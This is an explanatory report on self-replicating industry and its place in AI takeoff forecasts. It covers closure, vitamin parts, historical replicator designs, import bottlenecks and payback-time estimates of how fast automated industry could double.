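# Self-Replicating Industry and AI Takeoff: How Doubling Times Are Estimated and What They Leave Out

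## What self-replicating industry means and how doubling works

Self-replicating industry is a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that can together produce another set like itself, with machines doing all the work. No such industry exists. Mathematicians and engineers have discussed the idea since the late 1940s. It has recently reappeared in forecasts about artificial intelligence, because AI that could run machines as well as people do would supply labor, the one input that industry cannot make for itself. An industry that makes all its own inputs grows in proportion to its size, as a colony of bacteria does, and the usual measure of its speed is the time it takes to double. Published estimates of that time range from days to years.

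### The thing that replicates

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, expect self-replication to involve many machines spread over many factories, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. These machines could reproduce only as a group, and a single robot that builds a copy of itself is probably the wrong picture. A copper mine, a motor plant or a chip factory cannot copy itself, but a collection that includes all of them and every other link in the chain could. The share of its own needs that such a collection can cover is called its closure, and determining how large that share can be is a hard engineering problem.

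Industry already reproduces itself in a loose sense. Samuel Butler made this point in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field. Butler observed that machines make most machines. They need people to set them to it, he wrote, but red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. On this view, a steel mill, a machine-tool shop and their staff are one reproducing system. The modern proposal is to replace the staff with machines that the system can build itself.

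### From von Neumann to AI forecasting

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious treatment of machine replication in lectures in 1948 and 1949. In the best-known version, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a machine sits in a stockroom of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It uses the tape twice, first following the instructions to build a new body, then copying the tape without interpreting it and giving the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on without end.

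Von Neumann also noticed that replication becomes trivial if the parts in the stockroom are complicated enough. Participants in a later NASA study imagined a robot that "replicates" by pushing a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Any claim of self-replication therefore depends on what the stockroom holds. According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted a machine that could do arbitrary useful work besides reproducing.

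In 1956 another mathematician, Edward F. Moore, proposed a self-replicating machine that needed no stockroom. His article in *Scientific American*, which Freitas and Merkle reprint at length, described an "artificial living plant" that would sit on a seashore, run on sunlight, and draw its materials from the air, sea water and sand. Its owners would harvest it, perhaps for the magnesium in its frame. Moore admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be much simpler to design, but a factory produces goods at a constant rate, whereas the plants would multiply. If each took a year to produce another, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 years. Moore saw that they would soon fill the oceans and continents, and suggested building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them. The physicist Freeman Dyson, commenting in 1972, thought people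 might restrict such machines for aesthetic or ecological reasons and leave corals and oysters to gather minerals.

Nobody built Moore's plant. Around 1980 a NASA team studied replicating systems for use in space, and Freitas and Merkle link that work to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied the idea at the molecular scale. Drexler described an assembler of about a billion atoms that would place a million atoms a second and so copy itself in a thousand seconds.

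The current revival comes from AI forecasters. In the series *AI industrial takeoff*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, names Carl Shulman (2023), Davidson and Hadshar as its radical wing. He contrasts them with economists such as Daron Acemoglu, most of whom expect AI to add at most a few percentage points of growth. Moore had to imagine a new machine compact and simple enough to run unattended, whereas the forecasters start with existing industry, whose processes already work, and ask what would happen if AI and robots replaced its staff. This avoids much of the design problem, but the resulting replicator is the size of a national economy.

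### Why today's economy does not grow like this

Economists commonly assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, bases its explanation on this assumption. A society can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, and doubling the size of a factory without adding workers does not double its output.

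A standard textbook formula shows how much labour matters to growth. In it, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (the stock of machines, buildings and infrastructure) and L is labour. Doubling both K and L doubles output. Doubling K alone multiplies output by only the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, while the amount of repair and replacement needed doubles. If capital keeps growing while labour stays fixed, upkeep eventually absorbs all investment. If machines can do everything that workers do, labour becomes a kind of capital. Doubling capital then doubles output, which doubles the amount available for building more capital. Nothing in the formula slows this growth, but the formula leaves out land, ore and energy, which would also have to keep pace.

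Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people in the United States consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. Saving more would not speed up growth much, because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

80,000 Hours points out that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that robots able to replace workers will not arrive, or that people will not allow them. Far fewer people assume such robots will exist and still reject explosive growth.

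### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by a fixed amount each year, and exponentially if it increases by a fixed percentage, because each year's addition is then larger than the last. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of an assembler that copies itself. One assembler working alone makes 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the total doubles 36 times in those ten hours and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion.

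For steady exponential growth at a continuous rate g per year, a quantity that starts at X₀ reaches X₀e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

The g in this formula is smaller than the growth percentage in a news report, which compares one year's total with the previous year's. If that percentage, written as a decimal, is a, then g = ln(1 + a). The difference hardly matters at 3%, but it is large for an economy that doubles every year, where a is 1 (100% growth) and g is 0.69.

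Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. Twenty multiply it by about a million, and thirty by about Moore's billion. A small starting size therefore matters less than intuition suggests. An automated sector that starts at 1% of the size of today's economy needs fewer than seven doublings to match it. Each doubling also adds slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, and a process that has used half of a fixed resource is one doubling away from using all of it.

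All this assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If machines get easier to make as their numbers rise, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth becomes superexponential.

### How fast things double now

World output takes about 24 years to double. Inflation-adjusted World Bank figures collected in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* show it rising from $46.3 trillion in 1999 to $93.3 trillion in 2023. The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% growth for 2026, which The Korea Times reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), implies nearly the same pace. Growth used to be faster. Starting from 1962, output doubled in under 16 years, while world population was growing by about 2% a year, compared with 0.88% in 2023. Extra workers can explain only part of that difference (poorer countries were also catching up with richer ones), but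 the textbook formula does predict faster output growth when the number of workers grows faster.

The number of robots doubles faster than the economy. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that the world's robots had most recently doubled in six years. Newer figures from the International Federation of Robotics imply about seven years, with the stock of industrial robots, mostly factory arms, growing from 2.44 million in 2018 (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots*, 2019) to 5 million in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 400,000, or 9%, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones leaving service.

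| Increase over one year | Continuous rate g | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (world output, 2026 forecast) | 0.031 | 23 years | 230 years |
| 9% (industrial robots in use, 2025) | 0.086 | 8 years | 80 years |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 10 years |

The 30% row matches the growth in total output that, according to 80,000 Hours, the research group Epoch AI gets when it adds a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 to a standard growth model.

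A doubling time means little unless we know what is doubling. In Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, annual production of robotic arms was about 570,000 in 2025 and doubling every eight years, while production of humanoid robots was about 16,000 and doubling every six months. Either doubling time could truthfully be reported as the one for robot production. Epoch AI distrusts the humanoid trend, which starts from a tiny and unusual base. Moreover, ordinary companies with human staff build these robots, and a small industry can double quickly for a while by drawing money, parts and people from a large economy around it. Self-replicating industry would have to keep up its pace even after it had grown into a large economy itself and could no longer rely on a larger one for resources.

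### Intelligence explosion, industrial explosion, takeoff

Four terms from AI forecasting recur in this literature. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is, in roughly Binder's wording, AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production caused by automated industry building more automated industry. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, along with its effects on the world. Writers disagree on how quick a "fast" takeoff has to be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word only for takeoffs that take minutes, hours or days, and called those that take months or years "moderate". Others use "fast" more loosely, and in this report it means months to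 a few years.

The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion speed each other up. More factories mean more chips and electricity for AI. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, an intelligence explosion dies down once another AI expert without a body is worth less than the chip it runs on.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to begin earlier and run faster than the industrial one. AI research is a narrower set of tasks than physical work, produces plenty of written records to train on, and happens entirely inside computers. A developer that has trained a capable model can run millions of copies at once, but after the first good humanoid robot, making millions would take years of factory building. They also compare rates of improvement, with the computation a dollar buys doubling about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubling every year or less,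 and robots, by their guess, taking one to four years.

Forecasters disagree over how close together the intelligence and industrial explosions would come. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion of three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. Another camp expects both to build up gradually over five to 20 years, driven more by chips and robots than by algorithms, so its forecast depends heavily on how fast industry can copy itself.

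### Three stages, and a tenfold gain before the robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They call their work a rough research note, but the scheme is useful because it includes a stage before the robot factories.

AI-directed human labour needs no new hardware beyond sensors. Workers would carry phones or wear cameras and microphones, AI would watch the work and advise each person in real time, and it would use the same data to reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and in a later summary, *The industrial explosion*, they say it could do so within a few years. The figure is the product of three factors:

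- **Better workers, about 2×.** Studies of variation within firms put a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, at 1.6 to 1.9 times average output.
- **Better-run firms, about 3×.** Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. The authors stop at two because AI advice cannot quickly improve a firm's equipment.
- **More manual workers, about 2×.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

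The product of these factors is 12, which they round to 10. The factor for extra workers looks too high, because adding workers without machines, like adding machines without workers, yields diminishing returns. With equipment fixed, the textbook formula implies that doubling labour multiplies output by about 1.6. That correction alone lowers the product to 9.5, which still rounds to 10. The factor for better-run firms is less certain. Productive firms owe part of their lead to good staff, whom the estimate has already counted, and part to good machines, which advice does not provide. Using the low end of both sets of studies, along with the correction for equipment, gives a gain of about fourfold. Even that would be extraordinary, and it still leaves out the power and materials that the extra output would require.

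The gain from people working better happens only once, whatever its size, because there is a limit to how well people can work. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so if it took five years, output would double about every 18 months and then stop growing.

Further growth would have to come from autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines do every job, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the initial doubling time at around a year. That figure is for robots, and for some time it would be a poor guide to growth in the economy as a whole. If robots do 1% of physical work and their number doubles in a year, they then do about 2%, a change few people outside the industry would notice. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid, because existing equipment fits human bodies, and expect later designs to look less human as engineers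 rebuild the equipment to suit robots.

In this scheme, nanotechnology takes over when factories of ordinary size cannot build any faster. Small things, such as bacteria, generally copy themselves faster than large ones, so nanoscale machines might double in number in days or weeks.

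## Which parts a factory can make for itself

If the number of robots doubles every year, the supply of every part in them has to double too. An automated industry can make those parts or buy them, and the more it makes, the higher its closure. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, tests for closure by comparing what a factory can produce with everything it contains and uses up.

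### Kinds of closure

Materials closure means that the system can extract and refine every substance in its own machines. Parts closure means that it can turn those substances into every component and fit the components together. *Are self replicating machines feasible* specifies that a fully closed factory has to make every part of itself and every tool that makes the parts. Energy closure means that the system generates enough power, in the right form, to do all this. Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside help, including the designs, the minute-by-minute control, and any know-how that nobody has written down.

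A system can do well on one kind of closure and badly on another. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from company mines and plantations and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% parts closure, but this was for the cars it produced. A self-replicating industry needs to make the parts of its own plant.

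NASA's team also asked whether a factory could make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. A plant that needs 200 bearings to copy itself in a year but makes only 50 will not finish the copy in that time, even though it has the right machines.

A machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which the factory must also be able to make. Whether the list of parts ever ends depends on how many new parts each one requires on average. If each requires half a new part, the final list is twice as long as the original. At nine-tenths it is ten times as long, and at one or more it never ends. The list can end, because existing industry, with its staff, already reproduces itself. Freitas and Gilbreath could not say how small a set of machines could do the same.

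### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Engineers usually state closure as a share of mass. Freitas and Gilbreath cite several studies of manufacturing in space that arrived at 90–96%, though for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. Their team called the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that animals need but cannot make. Chips, ball bearings and precision instruments were at the top of the list.

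Mass is a sensible measure of closure when a rocket has to carry the missing parts. At 96% closure, the cargo shrinks by a factor of 25. On Earth, a chip's weight hardly matters, and the difficulty is how much equipment it takes to make one. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that a few ounces of microchips require many tons of equipment. They put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 by mass. A factory could therefore make 99% of its own weight and still lack most of the machinery it would need for full closure.

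Raw materials show a similar pattern. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of itself. For any one element, this extraction ratio is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that refining recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Soil on the lunar plains is 13.2% iron, so a factory that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. The same soil holds 14 parts per million of copper. If copper makes up only 0.1% of the factory, it alone requires 75 kg of soil. The factory can extract every element from the same soil, so the scarcest one, relative to need, sets the total.

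Freitas and Zachary estimated that a lunar factory using the mix of 84 elements that US industry consumed in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to supply all its own materials. A factory designed around 18 elements would need only 45 kg. In both cases, the first 90% or so of the factory's mass required no more than 14 kg of soil per kilogram, and most of the digging was for the rest. They concluded that a designer should either import the last 5–10% or avoid rare elements from the start. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, which lowers these ratios, but different ores are found in different places and need separate mines.

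A factory that avoids inputs it cannot make can end up producing more slowly. Machine shops cut steel with carbide tips, which wear out and which a shop cannot make. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes going back to hardened steel tools, which a shop can soften, recut and harden again. A critic replied in the discussion below it that this steel also contains uncommon metals, and that specialists had chosen carbide because it was worth using. The shop with steel tools has higher closure, but it probably turns out fewer parts per hour.

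### Two designs that start from dirt

Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* says that most published designs have one of two problems. Some start from complex subsystems, which leaves little for the machine to make. Others start from natural materials and fail because they are too complex. The institute cites the NASA factory as an example of the second problem.

That factory would begin as a 100-ton seed on the Moon. Once unpacked, it would be 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells supplying 1.7 megawatts. Robots would strip-mine the surrounding soil and carry it to a chemical plant, and the refined materials would then be made into parts and assembled. Freitas and Merkle report that the team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, but was willing to leave some control to people on Earth. The seed would even include a chip plant weighing 7 tons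 and using 20 kilowatts.

The team chose one year as a trial value for the replication time, then estimated that a seed producing 100 tons a year would weigh 63 to 146 tons. The lightest seed in that range would make its own weight in about 0.6 years and the heaviest in about 1.5. Power estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath call all these figures crude.

They also say that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years. Their table shows that these are ten working years, or 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon stands idle through the two-week nights. Doubling once per working year would give only 51,200 tons by then. The million-ton figure comes from a second column, in which all existing machines work together on the next copy and each copy joins in as soon as it is finished. In the notation used here, that is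 growth at g = 1 per working year, a doubling time of 0.69 working years instead of one. Over ten working years, this change multiplies output by 24.

In *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt described a design for deserts on Earth. Its robots, called auxons, would be 10–30 cm long and run on ceramic tracks among solar panels, with about one robot per ten square metres. Some would scrape up topsoil and others would feed it to electric furnaces. Lackner and Wendt kept the extraction ratio low by using only the ten most common elements in soil, and they worked out a furnace cycle that uses only chemicals made from those elements. Freitas and Merkle give the doubling time as three to six months.

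Showing that a system can meet its own chemical needs does not show that its robots can make all their own parts. *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article by Bass based on interviews with the physicists Lackner and Wendt, describes their system as able to copy itself with no material from outside. Freitas and Merkle find that Lackner and Wendt's paper does not demonstrate this. The paper does not specify what the auxons are made of, what sensors they use or what plant would make their chips. Lackner and Wendt were trying to show that nothing ruled the idea out, and their cost estimate ran from $1 billion to $100 billion.

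Bass also writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. Ten years allows twenty doublings, which would expand the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, or 16 years. At the shorter doubling time of three months, it would take eight years.

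### Two machines that people built

RepRap is an open-source 3D printer that prints parts for more printers. The RepRap project says the machine can make 70% of its own parts, while Foresight Institute puts the figure at about half. The share by mass is lower, at most about 20%. The project's RepRap specifications list 1,110 cubic centimetres of printed parts for a copy of the Mendel model, which would weigh about 1.4 kg even if they were solid plastic. *RepRap 3D-Printer* (Schleicher, 2012) gives the whole machine's weight as about 7 kg. The plastic, the electronics and most of the metal come from elsewhere, and a person assembles the machine. Foresight Institute treats assembly as half the job, so it calls RepRap about a quarter of a self-replicating machine.

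At the specified speeds, printing those parts takes 58 to 74 hours, so the population could double about every three days if printing were the only limit. It grew much more slowly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Starting from one machine, that is a doubling about every 75 days. The project had hoped that new machines would come from other owners' printers, but few did. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print printers, because a mass-produced one costs less.

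Fanuc, a Japanese maker of machine-tool controls, automated assembly but bought its inputs. In January 1981 it opened a $38 million plant where robots made other robots. Freitas and Merkle report that the plant ran one or two of its three daily shifts with nobody present. Fanuc expected about 100 supervisory staff to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. It planned to raise annual output to $300 million with 200 staff within five years, partly by installing its own robots. Output would have doubled roughly every two and a half years.

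The plant failed commercially and Fanuc eventually shut it, then tried the idea again in a new plant in 1998. There, a two-armed robot with a camera and force sensors assembles smaller robots from supplied parts. The new plant automates this assembly step, but it does not smelt steel, make chips or generate its own power.

| System | Size | Copying or growth time | What it makes | What comes from outside |
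|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory (design) | 100 tons | 1 working year, assumed | All materials, parts and energy, as a goal | Possibly control |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons (design) | Robots of 10–30 cm on a solar field | 3–6 months | Metals, silicon and process chemicals | Unclear for chips and sensors |
| RepRap Mendel (built) | About 7 kg | About 3 days of printing, plus assembly | 50–70% of parts, at most a fifth of mass | Electronics, metal, plastic, assembly |
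| Fanuc plant (built) | $38 million | Output planned to double in about 2.5 years | Robots | Materials, energy, supervision |

The short times in the table are for an unbuilt design and a machine that makes a fifth of its own parts by weight. No system in the table has combined high closure with fast copying.

### What happens when an import runs short

A system with partial closure can still grow fast for a while. Suppose its size grows at a rate g, each new copy needs a fixed amount of some imported part, and the world's supply of that part grows at a slower rate s. If the system starts by using a fraction f of the supply, it will need all of it after

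t = ln(1/f) / (g − s) years.

If a self-replicating system grows at a rate of g = 0.7 per year, it doubles every year. If the supply of parts it can't make grows at s = 0.1, that supply doubles every seven years. A system that starts by using a thousandth of the world's supply will use all of it after 11.5 years, when the system has grown about 3,000-fold. After that, the number of new copies made each year can grow only as fast as the supply, about 10% a year.

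The slowdown in total size is more gradual. If existing copies last and the part goes only into new ones, then τ years after the limit bites, the system's size relative to its size at that moment is

1 + (g/s)(e^(sτ) − 1).

Its growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.45 after one year and 0.15 after ten, and eventually approaches 0.1. Over those ten years it grows 13-fold, compared with 1,100-fold if the rate had stayed at 0.7. If existing machines also use up the part, as they do cutting tools, the total's growth slows to the rate s immediately.

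By the same formula, each tenfold cut in the need for the scarce part postpones the limit by ln 10 / 0.6, or 3.8 years. Better closure postpones the limit only if it reduces the need for that part. A factory that raises its closure from 90% to 99% by making its own steel gains no time if what it runs out of is chips, or the precision gearboxes in robot joints.

Small imports also add up. Each copy of Feynman's proposed Autofac, a robotic machine shop in a one-metre cube, would need only about a kilogram of imported parts besides steel and lubricant, but a billion copies would need a million tonnes. The formula also assumes the system can take the world's entire supply. If other buyers keep half, the system reaches the limit 1.2 years sooner.

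In practice s would not stay fixed. A shortage would raise prices, and the system's own robots might help build more chip plants. That would increase closure, since those plants and the industries that supply them would then be part of the system that has to grow.

### The machine-shop argument

A machine shop is perhaps the nearest thing to a compact replicator that already exists. A machinist can use its lathes, mills and drills to make most of the parts for more of these machines. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay about self-replicating machines, called this most of an existence proof. Shops could keep copying themselves until they ran short of skilled labour, electronics or carbide tools.

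Real shops spend little of their time making their own machines. They sell parts to customers and buy the machines they need. The commenter explained this by saying that the world economy can reproduce itself from raw materials much faster than an isolated shop could. A lone shop would have to cut each screw itself instead of buying from a factory that makes them by the million. RepRap owners likewise bought their second printer instead of making it with the first. The world economy still takes 24 years to double because of consumption and a shortage of workers, not because factories are slow.

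Estimates of how long a shop would take to copy itself differ widely. Feynman took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which gave about a year of one machinist's work. A professional machinist he asked thought that was about right. The commenter guessed around five years, even excluding electronics, high-speed steel and other things the shop cannot make, and expected much of that time to be spent on repetitive jobs such as making screws. Feynman's list of equipment includes a special machine for screws, which may explain part of the difference.

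The commenter therefore objected that forecasts of very fast growth seem to jump from having no artificial replicator to having one that outgrows industry. The commenter asked why there would not be a long stage in between, with systems that can make most of their own parts but still need steel, chips and other processed goods from the ordinary economy.

Another participant replied that the system could make its own suppliers. If a shop produces one shop a week, every fourth product could be a shop for making mining or forestry robots, and growth would slow only modestly. Suppose the support plant (mines, smelters and their robots) has to grow in step with the shops, and building enough of it for one shop takes k times as much work as building the shop. The growth rate then falls from g to g/(1 + k). Devoting every fourth product to support makes k one-third, so a doubling time of one year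 becomes 1.3 years. If the support plant takes as much work as the shop itself, the doubling time becomes two years. The original commenter thought mining and forestry robots would slow growth quite a bit more than the reply suggested, because they have so many parts.

Once imports run short, making an input could be worthwhile even if the burden is heavy. With g = 0.7 and s = 0.1, making it beats waiting for the world's supply to grow as long as k is below 6. Before the shortage, buying is faster, so a growing system would tend to buy nearly everything at first and take over its suppliers' work later. The commenter was therefore probably right to expect an intermediate stage, but it need not be slow. In the example above, the stage lasts 11.5 years and the system doubles in each of them.

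Switching from buying parts to making them is harder, because the plants that suppliers use are practical only at a large scale. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible steel mill would serve about 15,000 of his one-metre shops, so a hundred shops would have to buy their steel. The problem is worse for chips. The 7-ton chip plant in NASA's design was meant for the electronics of 1980, and the AI that would run an automated industry today needs far more advanced chips. Such an industry would have to buy chips until it was large enough to justify its own plant, which would take a great deal of growth, and it would have to start building the plant well before its supply of bought chips ran out.

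## Estimates from payback time and learning

An industry that could make every part it needs would still take time to copy itself. The quickest way to estimate that time is to compare what its machines cost with what they produce in a year.

### Growth when machines can replace workers

In the textbook formula, growth slows because capital accumulates and workers do not. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, rework that formula for machines that can do everything people do. In the simplest case, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, and yearly output Y is

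Y = AK + BL,

where K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the amounts that a unit of capital and a worker produce in a year. BL stays roughly constant while AK grows, so machines soon account for nearly all output and the formula shrinks to Y = AK. If we count output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose industry reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year. Capital then changes by sAK − dK a year, and its growth rate is

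g = sA − d.

This rate does not fall as industry grows, but it depends heavily on s. If A is 0.5 and d is 0.08, capital doubles in 1.7 years when industry reinvests everything and in 4.1 years when it reinvests half. When it reinvests a fifth, roughly the American share today, doubling takes 35 years. Fast growth therefore requires people to consume less of what industry produces, even if machines can replace workers. Trammell and Korinek note that interest rates would rise to match A, here 50% a year, and that people could save more or less in response. Binder expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of what they produce.

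Davidson (2021) reported in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a wide range of growth models predict growth above 30% a year once capital can replace labour. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham adds AI to the textbook formula as extra workers, starting with 100 million and assuming, based on trends in AI chips, that their number doubles every year. Output grows more slowly at first, but approaches a doubling every year as equipment catches up. That rate follows from the assumed growth in AI workers, whereas in the AK model the rate has to come from A, which we can try to measure.

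Natural resources would slow growth a little even with full automation. Trammell and Korinek put the share of the economy's income that goes to natural resources below 5%. If the share stayed at 5% while capital grew a thousandfold, each unit of capital would still produce 71% of what it did at the start. They accept that resources could eventually limit growth more than this.

Machines could keep multiplying even if shops, schools and hospitals still needed people, as long as machines could make machines. In one version of the model, consumer goods and services still follow the textbook formula, and consumption grows a third as fast as capital. If machines doubled every year, consumption would double every three years.

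### Automating production and automating research

In the AK model with a fixed A, machines multiply but don't improve. Research could raise A. Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of research separately because it has different effects.

Suppose machines take over research while production still needs people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, estimated that US research productivity has halved about every 13 years since 1930. On its figures, research effort has to double roughly three times for the economy's technology to double once. So after technology doubles, keeping up the same pace takes about eight times as much research, but output and the supply of research machines have only doubled. Progress slows, and with a constant population it cannot stay exponential.

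The takeoff might still begin with an explosion of AI capability, even without automated factories. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Chips and software are also exceptions to the general pattern, because doubling research in those fields has more than doubled performance. An explosion of AI capability could also bring automated factories sooner, since designing machines that replace factory workers is a research problem.

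Automated production grows exponentially even if research doesn't raise A. If A does rise, the robots might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

### What American factories imply

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate A from the accounts of US manufacturing. In 2022 the sector used $5.4 trillion of physical capital and had a value added (sales minus purchased inputs) of $2.6 trillion. Dividing capital by value added gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which they take as a rough doubling time.

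Their note contains two errors that do not change the result. It gives both totals in billions, which would mean that each of about 13 million manufacturing workers added only $200 of value in a year. It also inverts the formula. Value added divided by capital is 0.48, which is A, and the payback time is 1/A. The formula for their robot estimate is also inverted, but the arithmetic in the text divides in the correct order in both cases.

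Payback time and doubling time are not quite the same, however. If industry reinvests everything, and each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, then g = A before depreciation and

doubling time = 0.69 × payback time.

That lowers the estimate from 2.1 years to 1.4. Depreciation raises it again, to 1.7 years if 8% of capital wears out annually and to 2.1 years if 15% does. Payback time therefore slightly overestimates doubling time at ordinary rates of wear.

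Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster costs more, but they consider this effect small. The estimate also leaves out people's wages, which make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than people, and factories that run day and night to more than make up for the remaining cost. Finally, they assume that very capable AI managing the machines would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which accounts for the whole reduction to a year or less.

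Manufacturing also cannot copy itself alone. It needs mines, railways and power stations, and Binder notes that expanding electricity generation takes a great deal of capital. If a fifth of the value of each new machine came from suppliers with a payback time of five years, the payback time for the whole chain would be 2.7 years. Much of what manufacturers make today is also food, medicine and other goods that are not used to build anything. Dividing one total by another cannot show whether plants that make machine tools would need more or less capital than plants that make biscuits, but an industry-by-industry calculation can.

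### What a robot's earnings imply

The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because the robot works day and night, and by two because AI direction makes it as productive as the best human workers, which gives $240,000 a year. They assume the robot costs $100,000, when current prices range from $30,000 to $150,000, so it would earn back its price in five months.

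They do not believe that robots would double that fast. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If robots are to double in one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in one year, which multiplies that charge by ten. Let T be the doubling time in years and φ the share of the robot's price that pays for factories and their equipment. In units of $100,000, earnings cover costs when

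2.4T = (1 − φ) + 10φ/T.

T is 1.1 years if φ is 20%, 1.6 years if φ is 50%, and would be 2.0 years if the whole price were factory cost. These estimates match the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by a rougher argument, which also allows for the cost of building factories in weeks. They then suppose that half the cost of a robot is human thinking that AI would do almost for free, and again get about a year or less.

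Both of Davidson and Hadshar's methods get to a year by assuming that AI makes everything more productive, so their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would. Without those gains, the first method gives two years, and the second, with the same range of φ and earnings of $120,000, gives 1.7 to 2.9 years. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot method, and their wording varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

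Binder estimates that a robot would pay for itself much sooner, in six weeks. It costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI industrial explosion*, multiplies that wage by the 8,760 hours in a year to get yearly earnings of roughly $260,000. The five-month robot earns close to that, so nearly all the difference in payback time comes from the price. Binder's price assumes production on the scale of the car industry. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-size one.

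| What pays for itself | Cost | Yearly output | Payback time | 0.69 × payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing capital | $5.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Humanoid robot (Davidson and Hadshar) | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Humanoid robot (Binder) | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

An economy full of robots that pay for themselves in six weeks would take longer than four or even six weeks to double. A worker's wage measures what one more worker adds to a workplace that already has machines, power and materials. If only the robots multiplied, they would soon run short of these, and each extra robot would earn much less than $260,000.

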